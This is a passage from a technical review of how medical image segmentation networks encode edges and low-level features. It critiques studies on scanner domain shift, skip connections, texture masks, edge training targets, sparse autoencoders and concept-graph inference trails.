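The losses are far from symmetric. The network trained on GE's 1.5-tesla scans transferred well to Philips scans at the same field strength, but the Philips network did much worse on the GE scans. The loss therefore depends on what a network learned from its own scanner as well as on how different the two sets of images are.

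Shirokikh and colleagues then retrained either the first three convolutional layers, the last three, or the whole network on a small number of scans from the new scanner. The first three and last three layers have equal numbers of weights, so neither option had more to adjust. They measured how much of the lost accuracy each option recovered:

recovered share = (D − D_before) / (D_full − D_before)

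D is the surface Dice after retraining, D_before is the score without retraining, and D_full is the score of a network trained on the new scanner from the start. For the worst pair in the table, an increase in surface Dice from 0.09 to 0.48 would recover half the loss.

The amount of new data ranged from three scans down to every 48th slice of a single scan. Retraining the first layers worked better than retraining the last layers in almost all of these settings. With very little data, it also worked better than retraining the whole network. The same was true for a plain U-Net and for training with rotated and mirrored images. Shirokikh and colleagues plot these gains, averaged over the 30 pairs. Their explanation is that scanners differ mainly in brightness, which the first layers can relearn more easily than the last layers can relearn shapes.

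It might seem that early layers can't be both general edge detectors and specific to a scanner, but a short calculation shows how they can. Suppose a new scanner turns every brightness x into ax + b. A filter with weights w and an added constant c then gives:

```
w·(ax + b) + c  =  a(w·x) + b·Σw + c
```

Dividing the weights by a and subtracting (b/a)·Σw from the constant restores the original response exactly. A later layer cannot correct the response as easily, because the ReLU has already cut it off at the wrong level. For an edge filter, Σw is zero, so the shift b has no effect. The filter still responds at the same edges, and only the strength of the response changes.

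Real scanners differ in more complicated ways. Shirokikh and colleagues had already scaled all brightness values to between 0 and 1, which removes many of these simple differences, though a few very bright points can distort the scale. Scanners can also change how bright one tissue looks compared with another, so an edge can weaken, vanish or reverse its polarity, and rescaling a filter can't correct this.

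Wilm, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, measured the change at each layer directly. They used the Hellinger distance, which compares how often a feature map takes each range of values before and after the images change:

H = √(1 − Σ√(p·q))

Here p and q are the shares of values in one range before and after the change, and the sum runs over all ranges. H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. When Wilm and colleagues darkened artificial images of malaria cells by a quarter, H was highest at the first encoder level and fell steadily towards the bottleneck.

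We would also expect this result from edge detectors. If an image becomes a quarter darker, every response of a zero-sum filter with no added constant becomes a quarter weaker. This shifts the distribution of values without moving the edges. Wilm and colleagues also averaged each map over large blocks before comparing, so their measure depends on how strong the responses are and little on their exact position.

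Researchers were concerned that skip connections copy sensitive early feature maps straight into the decoder. To test this, they removed the connections one at a time, starting at the highest resolution. The networks had encoders of 18 or 34 layers, pre-trained on photographs. The medical data were microscope slides of dog tumours from several slide scanners and heart MRI scans from four manufacturers' machines.

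Removing only the top connection gave the best results overall. IoU rose by up to 10% on images from the scanner used in training and by up to 13% on images from other scanners. With the smaller encoder, however, the network for finding dividing cells did not always improve on new scanners. Removing all four connections usually made the outlines worse, although that version still beat the full U-Net on slides of skin tumours.

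The improvement on familiar scanners surprised Wilm and colleagues, who suggest that differences between patients and in tissue staining act like a small change of scanner. The decoder placed borders well in these tasks without the finest early maps, though it still received maps from the second level, where edges remain quite precise. The benefit may be smaller in everyday practice, because Wilm and colleagues deliberately left out the random colour changes that engineers often use to make a network less sensitive to such differences.

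Ultrasound gives similar results for a different reason. In *Fine tuning U-Net for ultrasound image segmentation*, Amiri, Brooks and Rivaz (2020) adapted a U-Net trained on natural images to breast ultrasound. Retraining the encoder with the decoder frozen worked substantially better than retraining the decoder with the encoder frozen. Starting with the shallow layers and gradually adding deeper ones also worked better than starting with the deep layers. They did not see the same pattern on X-rays.

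Amiri and colleagues point to speckle, the grainy interference pattern that covers ultrasound images. A small edge filter responds to every grain, so a filter that works on photographs gives a very noisy map on ultrasound. An early layer can reduce the noise by averaging along the edge, as the Prewitt filter does when it adds up three rows. This would change the filter's shape, whereas rescaling alone could correct for brightness. X-rays have no speckle, which may be why the early layers needed less adjustment there.

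### Texture masks that detect edges

Abdullah, Billah and colleagues (2026), in *Improving deep learning explainability by elucidating texture-based learning patterns*, report results that can be read as favouring texture over edges. They filtered every training image with one type of Laws' mask, a hand-designed filter for measuring texture, and trained a new network on the filtered images. The networks outlined lesions on mammograms, skin lesions in close-up photographs and polyps in endoscopy images. They tested six architectures, including U-Net, and repeated everything on contrast-enhanced images, for 36 tests in total.

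The level-edge masks ranked among the best three of nine types in 35 of the 36 tests. The exception was a U-Net on contrast-enhanced mammograms, where the best mask of any type reached an IoU of only 0.40, against 0.64 for the unfiltered images. Results on the images without contrast enhancement show how much accuracy the filtering cost:

| Task | U-Net, original images | U-Net, level-edge images | DeepLabV3, original images | DeepLabV3, level-edge images |
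|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Skin lesions | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Polyps | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Abdullah and colleagues conclude that texture-based representations, learned mainly in early layers, are enough for robust learning. This fits the small loss for DeepLabV3 but not the larger loss for the U-Net on polyps.

The word "texture" is also misleading here. Each of Laws' 5×5 masks multiplies one list of five numbers, running down the grid, by another running across it:

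```
Level  L5 =  1   4   6   4   1
Edge   E5 = -1  -2   0   2   1
Spot   S5 = -1   0   2   0  -1
```

The level-edge mask smooths in one direction and takes a difference in the other, as the Prewitt filter V does on a smaller grid. It gives 0 on a flat patch and 48 on the vertical edge from the earlier test image. The edge-edge mask, which came in the top three 30 times, gives 0 on that vertical edge, 9 on the corner and −5 on the diagonal edge. The level-spot mask, with 28 top-three places, responds most strongly to thin lines. The three most successful masks therefore detect edges, corners and lines, and the study could equally well count as evidence for edges.

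An edge-filtered image still contains most of the original brightness information, so this result does not show that networks ignore everything except edges. If a row of pixels has the values 2, 2, 5, 5 and 4, the differences between neighbours are 0, 3, 0 and −1, and adding them up from the left recovers the row except for its starting value. A network can learn to do something similar as long as the filtered image keeps its positive and negative values. The drawn vessel outlines that dos Santos Silva and Comin used lacked the strength and sign of each edge, and their U-Net did far worse on them. The difference between the two studies suggests that segmentation networks depend on how strong an edge is and which side is brighter, as well as where it lies.

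Abdullah and colleagues also compared the feature maps of networks trained on filtered and original images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern. They describe the scores for level-edge images as a sign of strong alignment, but those scores were between 0.28 and 0.34 for the U-Net. If the maps had passed through a ReLU, chance would produce about the same scores, because two unrelated maps of Gaussian noise with their negative values set to zero have an average cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32. The published scores are also averages across layers, so they can't show that the shared patterns are in the early ones.

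### Edges as training targets

Teaching a U-Net about edges should help if it did not represent them well on its own. Sahayam and Jayaraman (2024), in *Integrating Edges into U-Net Models with Explainable Activation Maps*, tried this on BraTS 2020. They ran an edge filter over the expert labels, instead of the scans, to find the outermost layer of voxels in each tumour region. They then trained the network to predict these borders as three extra classes, weighting border errors slightly more than errors on the regions.

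They trained six architectures with and without the extra targets. Mean Dice scores on the 125 validation patients changed as follows:

| Network | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.875 → 0.867 | 0.649 → 0.671 | 0.688 → 0.692 |
| V-Net | 0.873 → 0.869 | 0.673 → 0.675 | 0.664 → 0.678 |
| Attention U-Net | 0.863 → 0.820 | 0.679 → 0.656 | 0.646 → 0.660 |
| U-Net 3+ | 0.868 → 0.862 | 0.665 → 0.693 | 0.663 → 0.663 |
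| Swin U-Net | 0.860 → 0.858 | 0.682 → 0.675 | 0.641 → 0.628 |
| Hybrid MR-U-Net | 0.876 → 0.847 | 0.644 → 0.693 | 0.691 → 0.681 |

In Sahayam and Jayaraman's table, the tumour-core score rose in four of the six networks, the enhancing-tumour score rose in three, and the whole-tumour score fell in all six. These results are less favourable than their conclusion that every network except the transformer-based Swin U-Net improved on the tumour core and enhancing tumour.

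For the tumour core, the distance between predicted and expert borders, ignoring the worst 5% of points, shrank in five of the six networks. In the plain U-Net, it fell from 26.9 to 22.8 mm. For the whole tumour, it shrank only in the U-Net and V-Net, and it more than doubled in the Attention U-Net.

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. Some patients have no enhancing tumour, and if a network predicts even one voxel of it for them, BraTS scoring assigns a Dice score of 0 and a distance of 373 mm. One such patient can change the average Dice score by up to 0.008 and the average distance by up to 3 mm. The tables also don't include repeated training runs, which would show how much the scores vary by chance.

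The modest effect makes sense, because the border targets come entirely from region labels that the network already had. They add no information and only change which errors are penalised most, as the original U-Net did by giving more weight to the gaps between touching cells. This matters most for small regions, because the outermost layer of voxels makes up about half of a ball with a radius of 5 voxels but only 14% of one with a radius of 20. That could explain why segmentation improved more often for the tumour core than for the whole tumour. The whole tumour's outer border is also where oedema fades into healthy tissue, so the border targets there mark a sharp line that the scan often doesn't show.

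## Low-level features found with sparse autoencoders

Training a U-Net to predict borders does not reveal which edges it already represents. Inspecting its filters one at a time reveals this only partly, because even a simple filter like the Prewitt filter V responds to edges in several directions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that one unit may help encode several features because a network has a limited number of units. Each pattern then corresponds to a combination of responses across many filters, which is called superposition. Superposition works best when few patterns occur at the same position, because their combinations then rarely overlap.

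A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the responses of one layer, leaving the original network unchanged. At each position it receives x, the list of all the filters' responses, and rewrites it using a longer list of sparse features, only a few of which are active:

```
z     =  the k largest values of ( x·W_enc + b_enc ), all others set to 0
x̂     =  z·W_dec + b_dec
loss  =  ‖x − x̂‖²
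```

The encoder weights turn x into one score per sparse feature, and the autoencoder keeps only the k largest scores. Each remaining score multiplies its feature's direction, a fixed pattern of filter responses stored in the decoder weights. The sum of the scaled patterns, plus a constant, is the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂.

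The two Prewitt filters can serve as a tiny layer. Suppose an autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), all constants are zero, and k is 1.

| Image | V and H | Scores for vertical, horizontal, diagonal | Feature kept | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | 3 and 0 | 3, 0, 2.1 | Vertical | 3 and 0 |
| Diagonal edge | 2 and 2 | 2, 2, 2.8 | Diagonal | 2 and 2 |
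| Corner | 2 and 2 | 2, 2, 2.8 | Diagonal | 2 and 2 |

V responds to both kinds of edge, but each edge activates a different sparse feature. Without the diagonal feature, the best reconstruction of the diagonal edge would be (2, 0) or (0, 2), with a squared error of 4, so training favours a separate feature for it. The corner also activates the diagonal feature, because it produces the same two responses as the diagonal edge. An autoencoder of this kind can only separate patterns that produce different responses at the same position.

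### Curve features in the gaps

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, the classifier in which the Distill group had found gaps between the orientations of the curve units. These autoencoders penalise the total size of the scores, which drives most of them to zero, rather than keeping a fixed number of scores. When Gorton repeated the group's test with artificial curves, some fifth-layer features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded in the gaps between them. A catalogue of single units can therefore leave out low-level features that the network represents.

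The autoencoders also split several mixed units. A second-layer unit that the Distill group could not classify split into features for colour contrast, complex striped patterns and brightness gradients in various directions. A fifth-layer unit that preferred boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-boundary feature of the same orientation.

A "double curve" unit, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, was harder to separate. It split mainly into two single-curve features, but a third feature still responded to both curves. When Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty, the double-curve response shrank and the single-curve responses grew. The third feature was therefore probably a flaw in the autoencoder, but the result also shows that the features depend on how strong a penalty the researcher chooses.

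Gorton examined photographs from ten levels of response instead of only the strongest, which avoids one weakness of concept masks. But Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples without counting how many features are easy to interpret. The fifth layer has several parallel branches, and the main experiment used only the branch with 5×5 filters. In a later run on the whole layer, many features were spread over several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also gives examples of features spread over several layers. An autoencoder trained on a single layer could miss such features or capture only part of them.

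### Sparse features in brain MRI networks

Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to medical segmentation in *Med-SegLens*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained a SegFormer, a segmentation network based on a vision transformer, separately on four groups of brain scans: 1,251 of adults with glioma, 99 of children with glioma, 60 of glioma patients in sub-Saharan Africa, and 576 of healthy people. They used a U-Net for comparison.

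Each autoencoder reads one middle layer and has 16 times as many features as the layer has channels. On average, 32 features are active per sample. The limit applies to a whole batch, so for 1,000 samples the autoencoder keeps the 32,000 largest scores. Complicated samples can therefore use more than 32 features and simple ones fewer. Ahmed and colleagues also tried an expansion factor of 8, which gave broad features that were hard to interpret, and one of 32, which left many more features that never became active.

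To name a feature, they take the images that activate it most, enlarge its activation map and calculate where the activation lies:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Label share | Activation inside one label, divided by total activation |
| Inside share | Activation inside all labelled regions, divided by total activation |
| Boundary share | Activation on the boundaries of those regions, divided by total activation |
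| Brain-edge share | Activation near the brain's edge, divided by activation inside the brain |
| Spatial entropy | −Σ p log p, where p is each pixel's share of total activation |
| Depth | Average distance from the brain's edge, weighted by activation and scaled from 0 (surface) to 1 (deep) |

Two further measures are the location of the centre of the strongest activation and how far a response near the brain's edge extends around the brain. The second could distinguish a complete brain outline from the one-sided response that V would give.

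A small example shows how the boundary share works. Suppose V, followed by a ReLU, runs over a bright square tumour of 4×4 pixels on a dark background. Brackets enclose the tumour:

```
1   1   0   0   0   0
2  [2   0   0   0]  0
3  [3   0   0   0]  0
3  [3   0   0   0]  0
2  [2   0   0   0]  0
1   1   0   0   0   0
```

The activation adds up to 24, of which 10 lies inside the tumour, all of it in the tumour's outermost layer of pixels. Ahmed and colleagues' formula does not specify how wide the boundary is. If the boundary is only that outermost layer, the boundary share is 10/24, or 0.42. If it also includes the layer of pixels just outside the tumour, the share is 1.

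A feature that responded equally to every tumour pixel would have a boundary share of 12/16, or 0.75, with the narrow boundary. A plain tumour detector would therefore score higher than an edge detector on this measure for a tumour this small. The problem is smaller for larger tumours, because the outermost layer makes up only about 10% of a tumour with a radius of 20 pixels.

Entropy measures how widely the activation is spread, but not its shape. With natural logarithms, the edge response above has an entropy of 2.40, about the same as a uniform response over 11 pixels. Shuffling the 36 values would destroy the edge but leave the entropy unchanged.

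### Early and late layers

Ahmed and colleagues compared early, middle and late encoder layers in the SegFormer trained on children's scans. Early features activated little inside tumours or on their borders. Their activation was diffuse, with high entropy, and aligned strongly with the brain's edge. Ahmed and colleagues interpret these features as coarse anatomical context. Middle-layer features responded more to tumours and their borders. Late features were the most concentrated, with the largest share of activation inside tumours and the greatest depth.

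General edge detectors could produce some of these values. A tumour with a radius of 20 pixels has a perimeter of about 126 pixels, and a brain outline with a radius of 70 pixels has a perimeter of about 440. A feature that responded equally to both would have only 22% of its activation on the tumour's border, and responses to the ventricles and the folds of the brain would lower this share further.

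The high entropy is harder to explain if the early features trace only a clean outline. A line two pixels wide around the brain covers about 880 pixels, so its entropy is at most 6.8, whereas an even response across a 3,000-pixel tumour has an entropy of 8.0. If the early features had higher entropy than the late tumour features, they probably responded over large areas or along many edges.

Diffuse early features are also more likely in SegFormer than in a U-Net, because SegFormer's first stage works on a grid four times coarser than the image and its attention layers can combine information from anywhere in the slice. First-level filters in the original U-Net cover at most 5×5 pixels. The comparison of layers therefore does not directly test early U-Net filters.

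Ahmed and colleagues compared a U-Net and a SegFormer at a middle layer. For 100 adult cases, they added up the activation of every sparse feature and grouped the features into tumour, background and boundary. Tumour features accounted for 2.8% of the activation in the U-Net and 28.8% in the SegFormer. They conclude that the U-Net relies almost exclusively on background features.

Total activation is a poor measure of how much a network relies on a feature because it grows with area. A 3,000-pixel tumour fills about 5% of a BraTS slice. If tumour and background features responded equally strongly in their own areas, tumour features would account for about 5% of the activation. The U-Net's 2.8% could therefore come from tumour features that respond about half as strongly as background ones, and the network might still depend on them heavily. SegFormer's 28.8% would require tumour features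 that respond about seven times as strongly as background ones, or that also respond outside the tumour.

The layers may not be equivalent either. If the U-Net's middle layer were at the third encoder level, its units would cover at most 32×32 pixels, too few to contain a large tumour. Part of the difference could then come from how little of the image each unit covers.

### Features that all cohorts share

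To compare cohorts, Ahmed and colleagues paired the features of each autoencoder with those of another using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder weights and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in each. The adult and pediatric glioma cohorts shared 58.9% of features, while the sub-Saharan and healthy cohorts shared 19.2%. Features common to all four cohorts can therefore make up at most 19.2% of the total.

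These common features mostly encoded stable anatomy, background and boundaries. Scaling them in the SegFormer trained on adults barely changed the Dice scores for any of the three tumour cohorts, and scaling random features had a similarly small effect. Scaling features specific to adults strongly changed the adult scores but only weakly changed the scores for the other two cohorts.

This does not show that the network can work without boundary features. The experiment scaled a mixed group of features, so it cannot isolate the effect of the boundary features. Scaling also changes the strength of an edge response but not its location, and SegFormer's normalisation layers can undo part of the change. SegFormer's decoder also receives maps from all four encoder stages, much as a U-Net's decoder receives early maps through skip connections, so edge information from earlier stages can reach the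 output even if a middle layer is altered.

A real effect could also barely change the Dice score. For a round tumour with a radius of 20 pixels, an outline half a pixel outside the true border all the way round still has a Dice score of 0.975. A more informative test would be to silence only the boundary features, in an early layer as well as a middle one, and measure the distance between the predicted and expert borders.

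It is also unclear what makes a feature "shared". Cosine similarity compares channels by position, but separately trained networks generally do not order their channels the same way, so two networks with identical edge detectors could share almost no features by this measure. The high overlaps therefore suggest that the networks started from the same weights, perhaps from pre-training on photographs, although the description of the training does not mention this. If so, the shared features may be those that training on brain scans changed least. These would probably include general edge features, which might remain whether or not they helped with segmentation.

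Ahmed and colleagues also present a swapping test as causal evidence. They replaced the activations of shared features in the adult autoencoder with those from the children's autoencoder, and the activation maps kept their shape. But shared features have similar encoder weights by definition, so they should give similar activations for the same input. The test confirms the matching but gives little evidence about how the network uses the features.

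### Correcting failed outlines

Background features had a clearer effect in another experiment. Ahmed and colleagues took the 60 worst cases from each tumour cohort and scaled the most active features by factors between 0.25 and 5. They report recovering performance in 70.6% of the adult cases, 60.0% of the children's cases and 63.3% of the sub-Saharan cases. The average Dice score rose from 0.253 to 0.430 for the adult cases, but by less than 0.05 in the other two cohorts. Most of the features that corrected errors encoded background, and amplifying them suppressed false tumour responses.

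The *Med-SegLens* experiment shows that changing some features can correct mistakes. It does not show that these features "directly cause segmentation mistakes", as the conference's lay summary says, because a stronger background signal could remove a false tumour even if the error arose elsewhere. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that clinics would have no expert outlines for choosing the scaling factor, and suggest using the network's uncertainty instead.

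The largest gain came from oedema features. When the SegFormer trained on adults processed children's scans, its Dice score for oedema was 0.394, mainly because it marked too much oedema. Suppressing the oedema features raised the score to 0.742. Filtering disconnected regions out of the finished outlines, a simple correction that uses no sparse features, had already raised it to 0.600, more than half of that gain. In the opposite direction, from children to adults, the SegFormer missed oedema, and amplifying the same features raised the score from 0.452 to 0.485. For the U-Net, amplifying the relevant features improved results in both directions. These experiments support the use of sparse features for anatomical concepts, but they do not test edges or keypoints.

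### Different features from repeated training

Ahmed and colleagues used one middle layer for their main analysis and say that combining scales might reveal more failures at fine boundaries. They note that their measures are hand-designed and require labelled regions, so features with diffuse or overlapping activation may get imprecise names. The naming procedure also worked on CT scans of several organs when they changed only the names of the measures. They warn that different training data may produce different features.

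In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on language models and changed only the random starting weights between runs. They used the same two-way matching as Ahmed and colleagues, with a lower threshold of 0.7. Only 42% of features recurred in Pythia, a small model, and 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders that keep the k largest scores were less stable than those with a penalty like Gorton's, and larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their features. Many of the features that did not recur were still easy to interpret, so a single run can miss meaningful features.

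Sparse autoencoders trained on vision models also learn partly different features from run to run. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders several times on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and found an average similarity of about 0.5 between matched features. They take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the features recur, though many moderate matches could produce the same average. Changing 5% or 10% of the data gave a similar result.

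Their remedy restricts each feature's direction to a weighted average of real activations, though one version allows small deviations from that average. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the resulting stability to shared starting weights and the way the study measured similarity. Two autoencoders that start with the same decoder weights can end up alike without having independently found the same features.

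If the *Med-SegLens* autoencoders started from different weights, some of the 41.1% of features not shared by adults and children could differ by chance. If they started from the same weights, the 58.9% overlap could be too high. The study's stability test resamples features from finished autoencoders, so it doesn't measure the effect of starting weights. A better baseline would come from training several autoencoders on the same segmentation network, each with different starting weights.

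A feature that does not recur across training runs may still describe something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the useful signal. Unstable features had little effect individually but reflected a reproducible structure that each run divided into features differently.

Two autoencoders could represent the same edge directions with different features. Before the ReLU, the responses of V and H define a plane in which the direction of an edge is an angle. One autoencoder might have four features at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another might have them at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Both sets can describe every edge, but the closest features from the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. With a threshold of 0.8, no features would count as shared, so the same edge detectors could look specific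 to one cohort.

### Other sparse-autoencoder studies

Most related work concerns whole images or objects. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI slices and two large pre-trained networks, BiomedParse and DINOv3. Their autoencoders took one list of numbers per slice as input, so the features describe properties such as anatomy and scan type but cannot locate an edge.

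As a control, they also tested autoencoders on a version of BiomedParse with random weights. These explained up to 91.5% of the variation in the network's output, compared with up to 94.1% for the trained version. But in tests of recognising anatomy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the random network's sparse features scored at most 0.651, while the trained network's full output scored 0.907. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the features are meaningful.

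*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares features from DINOv3's final layer with labels from a segmentation dataset. *SegCompass* (2026) builds a sparse autoencoder into a language-guided segmentation system so researchers can trace which features contribute to an outline. Neither addresses the early layers of a U-Net.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on the first level of a medical U-Net. The settings from *Med-SegLens* would probably not suit that level. The original U-Net has only 64 feature maps there, so allowing 32 active features, half that number, would do little to force the autoencoder to describe each position with a few simple patterns. Gorton used smaller autoencoders for InceptionV1's early layers, with twice as many features as inputs in the first layer and eight times as many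 in the fourth and fifth.

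## How edges and keypoints feed into anatomical concepts

An edge response in the first layer affects the final outline only if later layers use it. In a U-Net, the response can travel down through the encoder, where each level combines edges over a larger area, and back up through the decoder. It can also cross the top skip connection and reach the last decoder layers almost directly. The other skip connections provide routes of intermediate length. For the original U-Net with padded borders, the routes compare as follows:

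| Where the response crosses to the decoder | Convolutional layers from scan to output | Receptive field at the crossing | Grid spacing at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top skip connection | 5 | 5 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Second skip connection | 10 | 14 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Third skip connection | 15 | 32 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Fourth skip connection | 20 | 68 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Bottleneck | 23 | 140 pixels | 16 pixels |

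### A border pixel on both routes

At the left border of a round tumour that is 40 pixels wide and bright on T2-FLAIR, a first-level edge filter like V responds as it would to any short vertical edge. On the deep route, second-level units can combine this response with neighbouring ones to detect that the border curves. By the fourth level, the whole tumour fits into one receptive field, so a unit can respond to a closed, bright shape. The bottleneck adds the surroundings, which help distinguish a tumour from a ventricle. But each position in the bottleneck represents a block of 16×16 pixels, so no single value marks the border's exact location.

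The response that crosses the top skip connection keeps its exact position. Two more 3×3 convolutions follow in the decoder, so by this route alone an output pixel depends on only 9×9 pixels of the scan, which is too few to tell a tumour's edge from a ventricle's.

A row of six pixels shows how the decoder can combine information from the deep route and the skip connection. The tumour starts at pixel 4. The deep route supplies one tumour score for each block of two pixels, and the skip connection supplies V.

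| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| V on the left minus V on the right | 0 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Deep score plus 0.1 × that difference | 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1 |

The deep score is ambiguous between pixels 3 and 4, but adding the edge response lets a cut-off of 0.5 put the border in the right place. At the edge of a ventricle, where the deep score is 0 throughout, the combined score with the same weights is at most 0.3, so no pixel is labelled as tumour. The edge response therefore determines the position of a border only where the deep route has already detected one.

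This decoder is too simple to be safe. An edge with twice the contrast would reach 0.6 beside a ventricle, so a trained network would need another unit that passes on edge responses only where the deep score is high enough. It would also need a copy of the filter with its signs reversed to detect the tumour's right-hand border.

### How much the skip connections contribute

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the usual account, that skip connections carry borders directly to the decoder, so the borders don't have to pass through the bottleneck. In its test on small, tightly packed shapes, mean IoU was 0.870 without skip connections and 0.943 with them.

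This second path may not be strictly necessary, because the bottleneck can hold as many values as the input. A slice with four scans contains 240 × 240 × 4 = 230,400 brightness values, and the bottleneck of the original U-Net has 15 × 15 × 1,024 values, which is also 230,400. Each bottleneck map is coarse, but different maps could in principle record where a border lies within each block of pixels, and the decoder could use this information when it doubles the resolution. Training may not find such a code, though.

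Results on skip connections in medical networks are mixed, as one would expect if training can partly replace them. *CARE* (2023) tested a network for rectal cancer on CT with zero to four skip connections and got the best mean Dice and IoU with all four. Wilm and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results after removing the top one. *Narrowing the semantic gaps in U-Net with learnable skip connections* (2023) added attention modules that rework the encoder's maps before the decoder uses them, which raised the Dice score on gland images from 87.71% to 91.03%. Copying early features to the decoder unchanged is therefore not always the best way to deliver them, even where they help.

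Among the brain-tumour networks of Natekar and colleagues, SimUnet scored 0.045 lower than the similar ResNet version on the whole tumour but 0.126 lower on the enhancing tumour (0.523 against 0.649). Enhancing tumour is often a thin rim, for which exact borders matter most, so the larger gap there fits the skip-connection account. But SimUnet also lacks residual connections, which could explain some or all of the larger gap.

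### Linking groups into trails

The 2020 concept-graph study tried to trace such routes between its groups of similar filters. To test for a link from group i in one layer to group j in a later layer, Kori and colleagues silence every group in the earlier layer except i and record the later layer's feature maps. They then also silence every group in the later layer except j and record the maps again. The link exists if the two recordings have a normalised mutual information above a threshold T:

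NMI(maps with only i active, maps with only i and j active) > T

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose each recording is either low or high at a given position, and both are low at 40% of positions, both high at 40%, and different at the remaining 20%, split evenly. Each recording is then high half the time, so if they were unrelated, every combination would have a probability of 0.25. The calculation is:

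```
I  =  sum of p(a,b) × log2[ p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]
   =  2 × 0.4 × log2(0.4 / 0.25)  +  2 × 0.1 × log2(0.1 / 0.25)
   =  0.54 − 0.26  =  0.28 bits
```

Each recording has an entropy of 1 bit, so the normalised value is also 0.28. It would be 0 for unrelated recordings and 1 for identical ones. Recordings that agree at 80% of positions score only 0.28. Recordings that disagree at 80% of positions get the same score, because mutual information ignores whether a relationship is positive or negative.

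Kori and colleagues give neither the threshold T nor the quantity they divide by. The divisor matters most for maps that are active at few positions, such as edge and keypoint maps. Suppose one map is active at 10% of positions, and another is active at half of all positions, including that 10%. They share 0.11 bits of information. Dividing by the smaller entropy gives 0.23, and dividing by the larger gives 0.11, so a threshold of 0.2 would keep the link with the first divisor and drop it with the second.

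The result is a graph in which each path from the scan to a tumour region is an inference trail. The paper publishes one for each region:

| Predicted region | Groups along the trail |
|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | Concave edges → white matter → tumour boundary → lateral brain boundary → inferior tumour boundary |
| Oedema | Concave edges → white matter → brain and tumour boundary → lateral brain boundary → lateral tumour boundary and midbrain |
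| Tumour core | Concave edges → white matter → brain and tumour boundary |

All three start with the same two groups, so whatever separates enhancing tumour from oedema must come later. Kori and colleagues summarise the sequence as the brain's outer edges and keypoints, then white and grey matter, then the tumour's boundary and finally its interior. The enhancing-tumour trail is less orderly than that, since it returns to the outline of the brain after it has reached the tumour. Nor do keypoints appear in any of the three. (They do appear in one trail of the study's retina classifier, in a group described as blood vessels and keypoints.)

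Each published trail is also one of many possible trails. Five layers with three groups each allow 243 of them, so a reader would need to know how many passed the threshold before treating any one as the network's reasoning.

### What the radiologist said

Kori and colleagues showed the trail to a certified radiologist, who commented mostly favourably. The radiologist noted that the highlighted area moves from the sides of the brain towards the middle, and said the step-by-step segmentation was consistent with how radiologists think. The radiologist also considered it useful in itself to mark the tumour's boundary, because this helps neurosurgeons avoid healthy tissue during a biopsy or tumour removal, and thought that pictures of groups that focus on the boundary and the core would increase trust in the network.

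But the radiologist cautioned that a neuroradiologist sees a glioma on a FLAIR scan immediately, and that this perception generally can't be broken down into steps like those of the trail. The radiologist's approval therefore means only that the sequence looks like a reasonable approach to the task. It can't confirm that people use these steps, and the radiologist's caution suggests that they often don't.

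Neither comment is evidence for or against the network using them. One radiologist looked at finished pictures with names attached, and a sequence from outline to tumour would look sensible however it was produced. A stricter test would be to mix in trails from an untrained network, remove the names, and ask several radiologists which trails look like reasoning.

### What a link can and cannot show

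Silencing most of a layer puts the network into a state that no scan would ever produce, which can hide real dependencies. For example, the two-layer corner unit described earlier adds V from one pixel below and H from one pixel to the right, then subtracts 4. On the corner image it receives 3 + 3 and outputs 2. If V and H belong to different groups and the test keeps only one of them, the unit receives at most 3 and outputs 0 everywhere. The graph would then show no link from either edge group to the corner unit, although V and H are its only inputs.

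The test can also produce errors in the other direction. Suppose a tumour unit responds to bright tissue, and negative weights from a brain-outline group stop it from responding along the rim of the brain. When the test silences the outline group, the tumour unit fires all along the rim, so the recordings contain a response that does not occur in normal use.

Another difficulty with the comparison is that filters in one convolutional layer work in parallel, so silencing the others in the later layer doesn't change group j's maps. If the two recordings contain only those maps, they are identical and every link scores 1, as long as the maps are not constant. If they contain the whole layer, which fits the description better, the score depends on how much of the layer's response belongs to group j, so large groups have an advantage. In a layer of 64 filters, silencing the rest leaves 40 maps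 unchanged for a group of 40, but only 8 for a group of 8.

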